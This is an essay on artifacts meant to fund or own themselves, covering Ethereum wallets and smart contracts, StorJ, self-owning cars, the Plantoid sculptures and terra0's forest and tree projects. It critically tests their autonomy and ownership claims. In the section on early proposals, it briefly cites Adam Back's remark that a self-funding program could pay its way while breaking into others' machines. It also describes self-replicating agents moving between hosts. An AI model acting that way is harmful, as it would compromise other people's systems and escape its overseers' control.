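# Artifacts that fund and own themselves, from blockchain sculptures to companies without members

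## Wallets, smart contracts and the question of precariousness

A self-funding artifact is a machine, a sculpture or a piece of software that covers its running costs from income it receives and spends itself. A self-owning artifact has no outside owner, either in practice, because nobody else can move its funds, or in law, because no other person holds title to it. Since the 2010s, artists, engineers and legal scholars have tried to create one or both kinds, mostly using cryptocurrency. Their projects include mechanical flowers that collect donations and commission more flowers, a plan for a forest that sells its own timber, AI programs that pay for the computers they run on, and a legal argument for companies without members. Some of the people behind these projects describe them as forms of life, which raises the philosophical question of whether an artifact that stops when its money runs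 out is precarious in the way an organism is.

### Keys and accounts

A bank checks who people and organisations are before opening accounts for them. Cryptocurrencies require neither a bank nor an identity check. Payments are recorded on a blockchain, a ledger that many computers copy and update under common rules. The network accepts a payment if it carries a valid digital signature, which the payer produces with the account's private key, a secret number. On Ethereum, a widely used blockchain whose currency is ether, the key is 64 hexadecimal characters long, and the account's public address is calculated from it. According to *Ethereum accounts*, a page of the network's developer documentation, creating an account is free, and users hold only the keys to their cryptocurrency, while the funds themselves stay on the ledger.

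A program can carry out this procedure without a human being. It generates a random number, and from then on it has an account. (People often call the account and its key together a "wallet", though strictly a wallet is the application for using them.) But a key is only a number, so a copy works as well as the original. If a developer generates the key, puts it on the program's server and keeps a backup at home, the developer and the program both control the money, and the signatures on the ledger look the same whichever of them signs. Checking a claim that an artifact controls its own funds therefore means finding out who else has had access to the key.

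### Smart contracts, gas, DAOs and LLCs

A smart contract doesn't need a key. The term comes from the computer scientist Nick Szabo, whose *The Idea of Smart Contracts* (1997) proposed building the terms of a contract into hardware and software so that breaking them becomes expensive or impossible. He called the vending machine the "primitive ancestor" of smart contracts. It takes coins, dispenses change and goods at the displayed price, and protects the takings with a lockbox. He also imagined a car bought on credit, whose digital keys would go back to the bank if the owner stopped paying.

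On Ethereum, the term "smart contract" has the more technical meaning of a program stored on the blockchain that can hold money and pay it out by its own rules. It has an address and a balance like any other account, but no private key, so only its code can move its funds. Two limits matter for anyone hoping to build an independent artifact out of one. It cannot start anything itself, because it runs only when a transaction reaches it. It also cannot look up facts about the outside world, so it relies on an "oracle", a service that feeds external data to the blockchain.

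Ethereum's *Introduction to smart contracts* uses a vending machine as its worked example, in about twenty lines of code. Whoever puts the contract on the blockchain becomes its "owner", and the machine starts with 100 cupcakes. Anyone can buy one for 1 ether, but only the owner can refill the stock. No line of the code sends ether out, so if someone deployed it as written, every payment would stay in the contract permanently, and neither the customers, the owner nor the program itself could move it. The example is simplified for beginners, but it shows that an "owner" in a smart contract has only the powers that the code grants, and that a contract can take in money that nobody controls.

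Computation on Ethereum costs money, and the fee goes by the name of gas. Strictly, gas is the unit of computational work, and the sender of a transaction pays for each unit. In the example from *Gas and fees*, Jordan sends Taylor 1 ether. A simple transfer takes 21,000 units, the network's base fee is 10 gwei per unit (a gwei is a billionth of an ether), and Jordan adds a tip of 2 gwei:

21,000 × (10 + 2) = 252,000 gwei = 0.000252 ether

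More complicated operations use more gas. *Network fees* gives 184,523 units for a trade on Uniswap, an exchange that runs on smart contracts. The price of gas also changes with congestion, by up to 12.5% from one block of transactions to the next. If a transaction runs out of gas halfway, the network undoes its effects and keeps the fee. The network doesn't charge rent, so after the one-off cost of deployment, a contract with an empty balance stays where it is, and anyone willing to pay the gas can still call it. A program on a hired server, by contrast, has to be paid for even when it does nothing.

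A DAO, or decentralised autonomous organisation, is a group that uses smart contracts to manage its funds and votes. The members vote on proposals, and the contract that holds the treasury pays out when a vote passes. In some DAOs, according to *What is a DAO?*, the funds instead sit in a wallet shared by five to twenty trusted members, who carry out votes by signing. The wallet requires a minimum number of signatures, such as four out of seven.

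Code alone does not make a DAO a legal person, so some American groups use a limited liability company (LLC), a form Wyoming introduced in 1977. An LLC is a legal person separate from its members, who own it but are not normally liable for its debts. A contract called the operating agreement sets out how it is run. An LLC can own property that a blockchain cannot record with legal effect, such as land. CityDAO used Wyoming's later DAO law to buy 40 acres near Yellowstone National Park. Some legal scholars have argued that an LLC could even lose its last member and continue with a program running it.

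### Income, control and title

Suppose a vending machine in a railway station contains a computer with its own private key. Customers send payments to the machine's address, and its software spends the money on snacks and electricity. This makes the machine self-funding, but leaves open whether it is also self-owning.

A machine can receive money without controlling it, as a collection tin does. Control depends on who or what holds the key to the account. If the technician who installed the software kept a copy of the key, the technician can empty the account at any time. If the only copy is in a chip that nobody can read, only the software can move the money. The company that bought the machine still owns it and may unplug it, but the software then stops and the money stays on the ledger, where nobody can spend it. The company probably has the best legal claim to that money as well, because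 the machine is not a person and cannot own anything.

Lawmakers have begun to treat control and title of digital assets as separate questions. In England and Wales, crypto-tokens did not fit either of the traditional categories of personal property. The Law Commission's *The Property (Digital Assets etc) Act 2025 has received Royal Assent* describes the remedy, which became law on 2 December 2025. A thing can now be the object of property rights even if it fits neither category, and courts will work out the details. An English judge can therefore ask who owns some coins, which the ledger does not show because it records only addresses.

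Under *Control of Controllable Electronic Record*, a section of New York's commercial code published by the New York State Senate, a person controls a digital asset if they can enjoy substantially all its benefit, exclude others from that benefit, transfer control to someone else, and show that they have these powers. A cryptographic key is one accepted way to show this. The power still counts as exclusive if the system has a protocol that can transfer the asset by itself, so a company could let software do some of the spending and remain in control. A summary of the model law behind this section, on file with the Maine Legislature, compares control to possession. A thief can possess a bicycle without owning it, and somebody who copies a private key is in much the same position. The statute gives control to "a person", so a vending machine with the only copy of its key would have control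 in the everyday sense but not under New York law.

### The first proposals

The idea of software that pays its own expenses is older than Bitcoin. In *autonomous agents*, a message to the Cypherpunks mailing list, Adam Back (1998) suggested a market where programs would buy the processor time, bandwidth and disk space they needed. They could send their profits to their creators or use them to spread. Back also noted that a well-funded program could pay its expenses while breaking into other people's machines. His scheme needed a form of money that programs could hold, and Bitcoin supplied one in 2009. Bitcoin Wiki's *Agent* credits the first description of an agent that supports itself with bitcoin to a 2011 forum post by the user julz, and a fuller version to Gregory Maxwell, a Bitcoin developer, in the same discussion.

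In *StorJ*, Maxwell (2011) sketched a file-storage service. Users would pay in bitcoin for at least 24 hours of hosting and one download. Each day of storage and each byte of traffic would reduce the file's balance, and the program would delete a file whose balance stayed negative for too long. The program would pay for its own hosting out of these fees, and a profitable instance could start another with a different hosting company.

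Maxwell did not think the software of the day could work out how to move to an unfamiliar host, so he proposed that it buy the knowledge from people. Bidders would offer installation scripts and put up the full cost of the new instance, so that cheating would be unprofitable. The "parent", as Maxwell called the original, would test its "child", send it customers and take a share of its profits. It would shut the child down if the payments stopped or customers complained. Once the child had proved itself, the parent would repay the investor with interest and give the child control of itself.

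Maxwell also considered legal ownership. An instance could order a corporation through a web form and have it own the instance's assets. The corporations of later instances would technically belong to the users, under a charter that gave those users little authority. Maxwell believed this would make the program's autonomy "both a technical and legal reality". This overstates its legal autonomy, because the users would still be owners on paper. Its technical autonomy was also vulnerable, because an instance has to copy its wallet to somebody else's computer to change hosts, and a dishonest host could steal it. Maxwell advised using only hosts with a good record. The Bitcoin Wiki describes a more ambitious fix, in which the child creates its private key inside an enclave, a protected part of the processor that the host is not supposed to be able to read, and proves what code it is running before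 the parent sends any money.

Mike Hearn, a Bitcoin developer who had worked at Google, brought the idea to a wider public. He spoke about machines as economic agents at the Turing Festival in Edinburgh on 23 August 2013 (Duivestein, 2014, *The Future of Money*). His best-known example was the car that owns itself, which he later described in the BBC's *Could driverless cars own themselves?* as a thought experiment, not something he was building. Driverless taxis would bid for passengers, keep their profits low, and pay for their own fuel, insurance and repairs. They would hire programmers to improve their software and test new versions on half their pick-ups. They would use surplus earnings to order new cars, each of which would hand over part of its profits until it had paid off a "birth loan". In bad times a car might switch itself off in long-term parking or drive to another city for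 work. If it ran out of fuel for good, it would be bankrupt and could be salvaged.

Hearn did not say in the interview who would have the right to sell the wreck, or whose name would be on the registration. David Bailey, a car industry expert at Aston Business School, told the BBC that large fleets buy more cheaply, so they would out-compete single cars that own themselves. Any artifact that sells a service which a company can also sell has this problem, even if its keys and paperwork are in order.

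By 2014 the terms for such software were used somewhat inconsistently, and Vitalik Buterin, a co-founder of Ethereum, tried to clarify them in *DAOs, DACs, DAs and More* (Buterin, 2014). He used "autonomous agent" for software that needs no specific human involvement, so nobody even has to know it exists. He thought computer viruses already qualified, and that a more benign example would be a cloud service that rented more servers as its profits grew. He considered such agents among the hardest things to create, partly because a dishonest hosting company could replace them with copies that cheat.

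Buterin described a DAO as having "automation at the center, humans at the edges". The software makes the decisions, hires people for jobs it cannot do, and has internal capital to reward them. If people make the decisions and code merely enforces them, the result is a plain decentralised organisation. Buterin admitted that the border was hard to draw. His test was whether a takeover by colluding members would count as a bug, as it would in a DAO, or as a feature, as it would in an organisation that people are meant to run. Bitcoin gave a mixed result because in 2013, when an incompatibility between two versions of its software split the ledger, the operators of the large mining pools agreed in a chat room which branch to abandon. Buterin still classed Bitcoin as a DAO, though an imperfect one.

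The term "DAO" is no longer used as he used it. *What is a DAO?* describes "member-owned communities" that decide by vote, which he called decentralised organisations. People are in charge of a DAO in today's sense, so an artifact that belongs to one has owners.

### Cells and empty wallets

Maxwell thought StorJ would be the first digital lifeform to deserve the name. The enactive approach, a school of cognitive science, offers a way to examine such claims because it starts from how living things keep themselves going. In a single cell, the metabolism makes the molecules of the membrane, and the membrane holds the ingredients of the metabolism together. This is operational closure, an organisation in which each process depends on, and helps to enable, others in the same network. *Reformalizing the notion of autonomy as closure through category theory* (2023) traces the concept to the biologists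 Humberto Maturana and Francisco Varela. The cell is also precarious, meaning that its processes would run down if it stopped sustaining them. A stone stays a stone without doing anything, but *Open Ended Intelligence* (2015) says that precariousness makes the preservation of identity an activity. Because the cell can fail, sugar is good for it and poison is bad for it, regardless of what anyone else prefers. This is an intrinsic norm, a standard of success or failure that arises from a system's own organisation and not from its designer, unlike a thermostat's target temperature, which the householder chooses.

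A program that has to pay for its server looks like a similar case. According to the Bitcoin Wiki, an agent that cannot break even eventually runs out of money, and the hosting company deletes its account and the agent with it. Income pays for the server, the server runs the program, and the program earns the income. Ordinary chatbots have no such loop. *Transforming Agency. On the mode of existence of Large Language Models* (2024) denies that ChatGPT is a genuine agent, partly because it operates without precariousness. A wallet that can run out of money appears to supply that precariousness.

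## Plantoid, a sculpture that collects money to commission its successors

The Plantoid, a metal sculpture shaped like a flowering plant, was an early physical artifact with its own wallet. It collects cryptocurrency from people who like it, and once it has enough, a smart contract is meant to pay an artist to build another. Primavera De Filippi, an artist and legal scholar at Harvard and the French research centre CNRS, started the project in 2014, before Ethereum was running. She was researching the law of smart contracts, and she told Meier, in *When the Artwork Hires the Artist* (2026), that people looked at her as if she were describing a science-fiction film. She wanted to give them something they could see and interact with.

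The first Plantoid was shown at the Ars Electronica festival in 2015 as a work by Okhaos, an art collective founded by De Filippi. STWST's *plantoid*, a workshop announcement from an Austrian arts venue, also credits David Bovill, the artist and coder Vincent Roudaut and the metalworker Sara Renaud. According to CoinDesk's *This Robot Plant Needs You and Bitcoin to Reproduce*, the material came from an abandoned train yard, and the leaves unfurled one by one as the balance grew. *Crypto art* (2019) describes how visitors could pay by scanning a QR code and the sculpture responded with colours and sounds.

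De Filippi calls the Plantoid a "blockchain-based lifeform", an idea she explains most fully in her chapter of *Artists Re:Thinking the Blockchain* (2017). She means an algorithmic entity that is autonomous, sustains itself and can reproduce, through a combination of code and human help. The sculpture is its body, and its "spirit", or soul, is a smart contract on Ethereum that contains the rules for its growth and reproduction. *An autonomous flower that merges AI and Blockchain*, a post on Joho the Blog, paraphrases her as saying in a talk for Harvard and MIT that if the sculpture broke, she could make a new one and connect it to the same contract.

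### From donation to offspring

A cycle begins when people donate bitcoin to the Plantoid's wallet. In return, they get a vote on its successor and any other rights its contract grants, such as a share of the money that later Plantoids raise. The fundraising target varies with the sculpture's size and form. For the first one, the project page suggested "perhaps" $1,000, in a passage quoted by Furtherfield, a London arts organisation that later exhibited the work.

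When the balance reaches the threshold, the sculpture puts on a display of light and colour, and the contract opens a call for proposals. In 2015 Okhaos planned to find the designers, artists and coders itself, according to CoinDesk. In the version De Filippi's chapter describes, anybody can submit a proposal that follows the rules in the parent's contract, which she calls its DNA. The rules can specify the size or materials of the offspring, a percentage for charity, or who decides where the new sculpture will stand.

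Donors then vote by sending tiny payments to the Bitcoin address of the proposal they prefer. Votes count in proportion to how much each person has donated. After the vote, the Plantoid first pays a royalty to its parent and to the people who made it (De Filippi gives 1 per cent as an example). The rest of the balance goes to the winning artist, who builds the new sculpture and writes its contract. The new sculpture gets its own wallet and begins to collect money.

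With a threshold of $1,000 and royalties of 1 per cent for the parent and 1 per cent for the makers, the parent receives $10, the makers $10 and the new artist $980. A parent with the same threshold would need a hundred such $10 payments to finance one more offspring, so nearly all the money for reproduction has to come from new donors.

De Filippi calls this a "legitimate pyramid scheme" and compares it to multi-level marketing. Artists receive a share of what their Plantoids and all the descendants collect, so they profit when other people make variations on their work, whereas copyright usually rewards them for preventing it. The comparison is a little unfair to the artists, because recruits to pyramid schemes pay to join, while a Plantoid's artists are paid. It fits the donors better, at least where a contract promises them dividends, since these would come from later donations.

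A more serious weakness is that the voting rule lets an artist buy the commission. Suppose other people have given $500 and an artist adds $501. The artist now has a majority, votes for their own proposal and collects about $981, which is $480 more than they put in. They are still supposed to build a sculpture, but they are paid first. De Filippi herself said in the interview with Meier that if somebody takes the money and delivers nothing, it is unclear whether a legal contract exists and who could sue. She also criticised DAOs in which voting power depends on buying tokens, because people with money then decide what matters. Her criticism applies equally to votes weighted by donations.

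### The wallet and the metal

The original design used two blockchains. Donations and votes were Bitcoin payments, while the rules were on Ethereum. Furtherfield pointed out in its early review that Ethereum contracts could not yet manage Bitcoin balances. The contract had no private key, so it could not sign a Bitcoin payment. It also needed an oracle to learn how the donors had voted. Some other program, or a person, therefore had to hold the key to the wallet and pay the artist.

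In her chapter, De Filippi doesn't identify who holds the key to the Plantoid's bitcoins. She argues that a Plantoid answers to nobody, including its creator, because no single party can alter or stop its contract once it is on the blockchain. But anyone with a copy of the key could have taken the bitcoins without altering the contract. Furtherfield suggested using ether instead, which the contract could hold directly.

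Bitcoin Magazine's *Plantoids* said that nobody can buy a Plantoid "because it owns itself", though it noted that the law didn't recognise Plantoids as persons. De Filippi's chapter also says that nobody can buy one. When the blogger at her talk asked whether she owned the Plantoid she had brought, however, she said that she owned the physical object but not the code or the contract, and that she would probably be liable if it fell on somebody. Kate Vass Galerie's *Primavera De Filippi* lists Plantoid #5, which the gallery exhibited in Zürich in 2019, as "sold out". If someone did buy it, they presumably bought the metal and not the contract. In that case, a Plantoid can own only its funds, and only in practice.

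### How many Plantoids, and who paid for them

The first Plantoid raised little money at first. When CoinDesk wrote about it in 2015, it had received 0.01050490 bitcoin in online tips, then worth $3.38. It was in Paris at the time, pending a move to a location where more people could see it.

More Plantoids followed. The 2017 exhibition at Furtherfield included a pair captioned "mother and daughter" in the book. *Living Aesthetics* (De Filippi and Bauman, 2026) reproduces a photograph of Plantoids 10, 11 and 12 in Black Rock City, Nevada, at the 2018 Burning Man festival. Gazelli Art House's *Plantoid14* describes a 2023 sculpture made of scrap metal and electronics that measures 58 centimetres along its longest side. The same gallery's *Primavera De Filippi* page describes Plantoid16, also from 2023, which generates animated poetry when it receives cryptocurrency.

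The numbering therefore goes up to at least 16, but there appears to be no public list to confirm the total. There also seems to be no published record of how many Plantoids were paid for by earlier ones, and how many by galleries, grants or De Filippi herself. The words "mother and daughter" imply descent, but the caption doesn't mention whose money built the daughter. A completed cycle should have left donations, votes and a large payment to an artist on the ledgers, where anyone who knew the addresses could look for them. Without a published record of such a cycle, it remains unproven that any Plantoid has financed another. De Filippi told Meier that she is often still the one who makes the Plantoids, which suggests that the cycle has not replaced her.

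*Gaka-chu* (2022), a paper about a self-employed robot artist, criticises the project's reliance on donations, which can lead to long waits and deadlocks. It concludes that the Plantoid is an important precedent but not an economically autonomous robot. The $3.38 supports the concern about long waits. A Plantoid short of its threshold can do little except keep displaying itself, because it has no other service to sell and cannot lower the price of an offspring.

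More recent Plantoids give each person who pays them a "seed", a non-fungible token (NFT), which is a unique blockchain record that people can trade. Seed holders vote on proposals, and the Plantoid receives royalties when they resell their seeds. De Filippi told Meier that the Plantoid "wants humans to speculate", because trading brings in more money. A buyer with no interest in sculpture may therefore still help pay for one.

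Generative AI makes some of the seeds. In March 2024 Sotheby's offered one, *'Bespoke Seedling of an Imagined Future' from Plantoid 15*, with an estimate of $7,000 to $10,000. The buyer would answer the question "What is the future you are dreaming of?", and the Plantoid's software would turn the answer into a video. The low estimate was seven times what Okhaos once suggested for a new sculpture.

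### Flowers also need bees

People do most of the work of running and reproducing a Plantoid, although De Filippi described it in her Harvard and MIT talk as "autonomous, self-sufficient, and can reproduce". Donors judge the proposals, because the software cannot assess art. Artists design the offspring, gather materials, weld them and write code. Somebody has to find a place to exhibit the sculpture and supply it with electricity. De Filippi, who described herself to Meier as the Plantoids' "ultimate caretaker and maintainer", maintains the software that links the sculptures to the blockchain, and this software breaks when outside services shut down.

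De Filippi told Verbist (2017), in *Primavera De Filippi*, that people are to a Plantoid what bees and butterflies are to a plant. This is a good answer to anyone who thinks that reproduction has to be unaided. Many flowering plants cannot set seed unless an animal carries their pollen, yet we still say that they reproduce. The bee doesn't have to intend to help, since it comes for the nectar, much as a visitor might pay to see the sculpture dance.

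Donors' preferences could also act as selection, since the sculptures they favor would finance more offspring and those sculptures' features would become more common. De Filippi expects this to produce separate species over time, while unpopular designs fade away. But this would happen only if donations determined which Plantoids have offspring, and that can't be checked because the record of who paid for what is missing.

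The analogy fails when the offspring has to be built. Once a bee has delivered the pollen, the plant makes a seed, and the seedling grows by itself from air, water and minerals. An artist who wins a Plantoid commission has to design and make the new sculpture. The contract supplies requirements such as size and material, so it resembles a client's brief more than a genome. A virus might be a closer comparison because it depends on a host cell to build its copies, though the cell follows the virus's instructions for making proteins, while the contract leaves artistic decisions to the artist.

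De Filippi has since made the Arborithms, which she described to Estorick and Shono in 2025. They are digital trees that exist only as tokens on a blockchain. Each has a genetic code that determines how it looks. When somebody breeds two of them, the offspring inherits genes from both, which is much closer to pollination than anything a Plantoid does. A person still chooses the parents, but the code makes the new tree.

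Her claim about autonomy has also become more modest. In the talk she distinguished decisional autonomy, the capacity to make one's own decisions, from operational autonomy, the capacity to run without anyone providing technical upkeep. A self-driving car that picks its route has decisional but not operational autonomy. By 2025 she was calling her works "semi-autonomous", because the blockchain provided the operational autonomy and people made the decisions. Even that term overstates the autonomy of the Plantoid as a whole. The contract may run without an operator, but the sculpture and the software around it need her repairs, and she conceded to Meier that autonomy is "an aspiration".

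Self-sufficiency is the least convincing of the three claims. A plant uses the energy it captures to maintain itself as well as to make seeds. In De Filippi's chapter, a Plantoid's income goes to the next artist, apart from royalties and any shares promised to donors or charities. None of it pays for the Plantoid's own electricity, repairs or exhibition space, so other people have to cover those costs. The Plantoid therefore does not fund itself as a plant does, even if it raises the full price of an offspring. Only its contract needs no upkeep, because Ethereum does not charge rent for keeping it on the blockchain.

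CoinDesk wrote in 2015 that the sculpture relies on bitcoin to stay alive. De Filippi told Meier that a Plantoid "cannot die" and that she designed it so people can give it money if they want it to reproduce, but don't have to. With an empty wallet it can't reproduce, but it can stay on display as long as somebody looks after it. If the gallery unplugs it, the sculpture stops moving, however much money it has.

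## terra0 and the attempt to let a forest or a tree own itself

A forest can earn money from timber, which already has a market, whereas a Plantoid depends on people who like it. In 2016 Paul Seidler, Paul Kolling and Max Hampshire proposed using timber income to make a piece of woodland independent of the people who had bought it, in *Can an augmented forest own and utilise itself?* Seidler and Kolling had started the project, terra0, as art students in Berlin, and their group took the same name. Their white paper cites Hearn's self-owning taxis and Maxwell's StorJ. The forest starts out in debt, like a new taxi in Hearn's scheme, but it owes the money to its human founders.

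### A forest in debt

The founders first buy land and sign it over to a "non-human actor", in practice a smart contract on Ethereum. In return, the contract issues them terra0 tokens, which record its debt to them. The white paper also describes a publicly funded version, in which anyone who sends ether to a separate contract during a fixed period receives tokens, and the founders use the proceeds to set up the project.

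Every six months, a program on an ordinary server fetches satellite images of the land and estimates the number, age and condition of the trees. An oracle copies the results to the blockchain, and a timing service activates the contract. The contract calculates how many cubic metres of wood it can sell without reducing the tree population, and offers that amount as "Woodtokens". These are licences to log, and buyers must fell and remove the trees themselves.

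Once the contract has saved enough ether, holders of terra0 tokens can sell them back to it. When it has bought the last token, the forest is "the sole shareholder of its own economic unit" and could spend further income on more land.

Here is an illustrative example with invented numbers. The founders pay €50,000 for a wood and receive 500 tokens at €100 each. Each year the contract sells 60 cubic metres of timber at €50, which makes €3,000, and spends €1,000 on satellite images, the server and gas:

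€3,000 − €1,000 = €2,000 a year, enough to buy back 20 tokens

500 ÷ 20 = 25 years

If the running costs were €2,500, the contract could buy back only 5 tokens a year, so it would need a century to finish. Interest would also slow it down. If the founders charged 3 per cent a year on the outstanding debt, paying €2,000 a year would clear it in about 47 years. At 4 per cent, the first year's interest would be €2,000, so the debt would never shrink.

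In the white paper's estimate, a hectare of spruce costs €10,000 and grows 10 cubic metres of wood a year, worth €30 per cubic metre, so it pays for itself in about 33 years. This excludes running costs and interest. Seidler and colleagues call it a simplified example and note that it also leaves out the rising value of an ageing forest. Still, €300 a year is a return of 3 per cent before expenses, which leaves little money to pay for satellite images.

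It is also unclear what the tokens are. The paper calls them debentures, a form of debt, but also says they represent a share of the contract's property. If they are debt, the forest owns itself from the day of the transfer and owes money, but if they are shares, the holders own it until the last of them sells. The paper describes no way to make them sell, so a single holder who refused or had lost a private key could prevent the forest from ever becoming its own sole shareholder.

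A bigger problem is legal title to the land. A smart contract can control ether, but title depends on the law of the country where the land is, and a program is not a legal person. Seidler and colleagues are therefore wrong to argue that smart contracts let non-human actors administer capital "and therefore to claim the right to property". They admit that terra0 starts in a legal grey area and cite the Whanganui River in New Zealand as a precedent for treating nature as a person. But the river became a legal person in 2017 after a 140-year dispute, not by buying its status, according to The Elysian's *A self governing forest by terra0*. The article adds that two human guardians act for the river, one chosen by the government and one by the Whanganui iwi, the Māori people of the river.

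The founders would also keep a good deal of practical control. Whoever ran the image program could report twice as many trees as there were, and the contract would sell licences to log them. In the simplest version, the founders would have to adjust the program by hand whenever the forest acquired new land. By the paper's own count, this version would meet only three of seven criteria for an autonomous agent, which include replication and evolution. The most advanced version, a contract "no longer distinguishable" from a fully developed AI, would meet all seven, but the paper doesn't explain how to build it.

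### A tenth of a hectare in Brandenburg

The group first tested the idea on a plot about 30 kilometres east of Berlin with roughly 100 conifers. According to the group's history on Weird Economies, the plot covered 0.1 hectares, and the group used it free of charge but did not own it. It tried counting the trees by hand and with drones before settling on satellite images, which needed the least work. But even one set of images a year cost more than the timber could bring in, and the group could not find buyers for such small quantities of wood. By the white paper's figures, a plot of this size would grow one cubic metre of wood a year, worth €30.

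A larger forest would have spread the cost of the satellite images over more timber, but the group couldn't afford one. FZI, a German computer science research institute, supported the idea at first but let the group down when it was time to deliver a prototype, according to crypto.news' *Ethereum's Walled Garden*. Kolling added that buying land in Germany was already hard without adding an experiment. So the plot never bought itself or even paid for its own monitoring. Only the technical system needed the income, since the trees would grow without satellite images.

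### Dahlias and a bonsai

The group then built smaller experiments. For Flowertokens, which opened on 23 July 2018, it grew 100 dahlias on a rack at Trust, a co-working space in Berlin, and tied each plant to an NFT. crypto.news reports that a token cost 0.09 ether, about $42 at the article's exchange rate, and that the sales covered the shelving, lighting, water and other expenses. A camera photographed the rack every 12 or 13 minutes, and software measured the plants and updated the tokens' data. At first the measurements were unreliable because the seedlings were too small.

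Buyers mostly kept their tokens in the hope of a higher price. The owner of number 36 asked for 300 ether, more than 3,000 times the original price. The dahlias had no money and did not own themselves. People owned the tokens, and Seidler said the owners could collect their flowers from Trust.

Museum of Crypto Art's *Terra0 launches Flower Tokens* dates the end of the experiment to November 2018. Flower 100 became an artwork, which Kate Vass Galerie's *Flowertoken n.100* describes as the dried plant arranged on a sheet printed with its trading statistics. In 2021, more than two years after the experiment ended, collectors of early NFTs rediscovered the project and paid high prices for the tokens, as Kolling recalled in Outland's 2023 interview *Simon Denny & terra0*. The group attached time-lapse videos of the growing flowers to the tokens. The marketplace OpenSea (2021) lists 48 of the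 original tokens repackaged in a newer format.

Premna Daemon, also from 2018, came closer to a plant that pays for its own care. It was a bonsai with sensors, cameras and a smart contract, first shown at the Schinkel Pavillon in Berlin. Visitors donated ether through a website. When the sensors indicated that the tree needed care, the system sent a small payment to the host institution, whose staff watered or pruned the tree or adjusted its light. Three other European institutions hosted it afterwards.

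Unlike a Plantoid, the bonsai spent its donations on its own upkeep. According to Weird Economies, the hosts had committed to look after it only when it paid them, so they would have had no duty to water it if its wallet were empty. It is unclear whether museum staff would actually have let it dry out. It is also unclear whether the tree alone controlled its money. Kolling told Outland, "We gave it a wallet", which does not establish whether the group kept access to it. The payments did not make the tree its own legal owner.

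Donors to Premna Daemon got nothing in return, and the group wanted to see whether people would give on those terms. At the Art Dubai fair in 2022, visitors to Seed Capital could instead buy a "certificate of care", an NFT, for each 15-minute period, but only while sensors showed that a potted plant had suitable moisture, temperature and other conditions. Early buyers might have preferred a neglected plant, since that would have kept their certificates scarce. The group therefore left the care to the exhibitor, Fingerprints DAO, and gave it a share of the sales. In Two Degrees (2021), described in The Elysian, the group auctioned NFTs of laser scans of a German forest. The NFTs would destroy themselves if global warming reached 2°C. This gave buyers a financial reason to care about the climate, though hardly any of them could do much about it alone.

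### One tree and its paperwork

The group returned to self-ownership with a plan for a single tree in New York, which it was to carry out in 2021 with the art institution SculptureCenter. A blockchain-based LLC, a type of company that Vermont recognises by statute, would lease the ground under the tree. The members of terra0 would own the company at first and then hand their shares back to it, after which it would have no members and would run on its code. The company would have been the legal person that the 2016 forest lacked, so the tree wouldn't have needed to be one. A landlord would still have owned the land, and somebody would have had to pay any rent.

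The New York tree was apparently never planted, since Kolling later described a tree in Pittsburgh as the group's first work on American land. The Pittsburgh tree, a black gum, is part of *A tree; a corporation; a person*, a commission for the 58th Carnegie International exhibition. Carnegie Museum of Art says it was planted in May 2022 on the campus of the Community College of Allegheny County. The group also founded the Pittsburgh Lobby for Tree Personhood, whose only goal is to have the tree declared a legal person. The organisation is a 501(c)(4), a type of US nonprofit that must promote social welfare but may also lobby.

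Under the plan described in The Allegheny Front's *Carnegie International project seeks legal personhood for a tree*, the college transfers the plot, a few square feet, to the nonprofit, which then lobbies for personhood, first in the city and if necessary at state level. If it succeeds, an LLC with the tree as its only shareholder takes over and sells NFTs to pay for the tree's care and perhaps its lawyers. Kolling told Outland that the tree would be both the sole owner and the board, which takes personhood and property "to its absurd conclusion".

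The last step, having the tree own the land through an LLC, looks unnecessary. The tree could own shares in an LLC only if it were a person with the right to own property, and then it could own the land directly. Whatever its legal status, people would have to make its decisions and sign its papers.

Descriptions of the project often overstate the tree's legal status. Fast Company Middle East's *This tree owns itself—and is fighting for its own survival* said in 2022 that the tree already owned itself. The museum called the tree the "de facto owner" of the nonprofit, while Carnegie Museum of Art's *terra0 Artist Thread* (2023), a teaching pack, says more cautiously that the tree "will eventually own itself". When The Allegheny Front visited in the winter of 2022–23, the college still owned the plot, though the transfer was expected soon. There seems to be no later report that the transfer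 took place or that any authority recognised the tree as a person.

The tree does not pay for its own care either. The museum hired Tree Pittsburgh, a local nonprofit, which waters and weeds around the tree and has fitted a plastic guard against deer. In return, the museum is due to receive an NFT certificate each year, which it may sell to recover some of its costs. It has also promised to stay with the project for the 99 years of the lease, which probably protects the tree better than the certificates do. The lease is longer than the 75 years that The Allegheny Front gives as the lifespan of a black gum.

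Mike Madison, a law professor at the University of Pittsburgh, told The Allegheny Front that starting with a 501(c)(4) was a sound strategy. In his view, personhood depends on whether a tree needs somebody to speak for it in court, as lawyers do for children in family cases, and not on whether it can feel pain. He expected opposition from property developers. Jake Milofsky of Tree Pittsburgh asked whether the tree would sue if someone hit it with a lawnmower.

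### Selling wood to be free

Jacobs and Utting, in *Forest Governmentality and the Struggle for More-Than-Human Sovereignty*, argue that the white paper "never actually moves beyond the ideology of property". Even if the law let a forest own itself, a forest that sold its trees to buy itself would still be a resource for extraction, though now on its own account. They also worry that soaring timber prices could lead the software to overharvest to buy more land. In her introduction to *TERRA0, enabling the forest to become an autonomous economic agent*, a 2021 interview with the group, Fischer similarly writes that the forest has to keep producing wood to stay autonomous, much as people in a capitalist society have to work to survive.

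The risk of overharvesting depends on the version. The simplest contract follows fixed rules that keep the tree population steady or growing at a set rate, so a high price alone would not make it sell more. The intermediate version is more worrying because it learns which trees are most profitable and grows and sells only those. But the simplest contract's rules mainly protect the number of trees, so a plantation of identical spruces could satisfy them while most other species disappeared.

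The debt adds to the pressure to log, because the forest in the white paper must sell enough wood to cover its purchase price as well as its running costs. This makes self-ownership a reason to log for decades, which is strange because the founders could cancel the debt.

In the interview with Fischer, the group said that whether its system increased biodiversity or merely extracted profit from difficult land was "simply a matter of a few parameters". This is true but concedes a lot, because people choose the parameters and the forest cannot object. By 2023 the group had become more critical of its first proposal. Kolling told Outland that selling logging licences was "an exploitative creation of value similar to conventional forestry", and Seidler called the paper's approach to value conservative. The group had rewritten the paper for a large land-art project with LAS Art Foundation in Berlin.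 The foundation's *R&D* (2023) says the new version acknowledges the people who care for the forest and speak up for it.

### Autonomous Forest

The result was Autonomous Forest, which opened with public discussions in November 2025 and began selling NFTs on 15 December. LAS Art Foundation's *Autonomous Forest* (2025) describes two newly acquired plots of mainly birch and alder at Reesdorf, southwest of Berlin. A German nonprofit association holds legal title to them. No contract sells logging licences, and the forest has no debt to repay. *The New Autonomous Forest Experiment on Ethereum* (Peaster, 2025) contrasts the 2016 forest, which took part in markets, with this attempt to remove a forest from "economic logic altogether".

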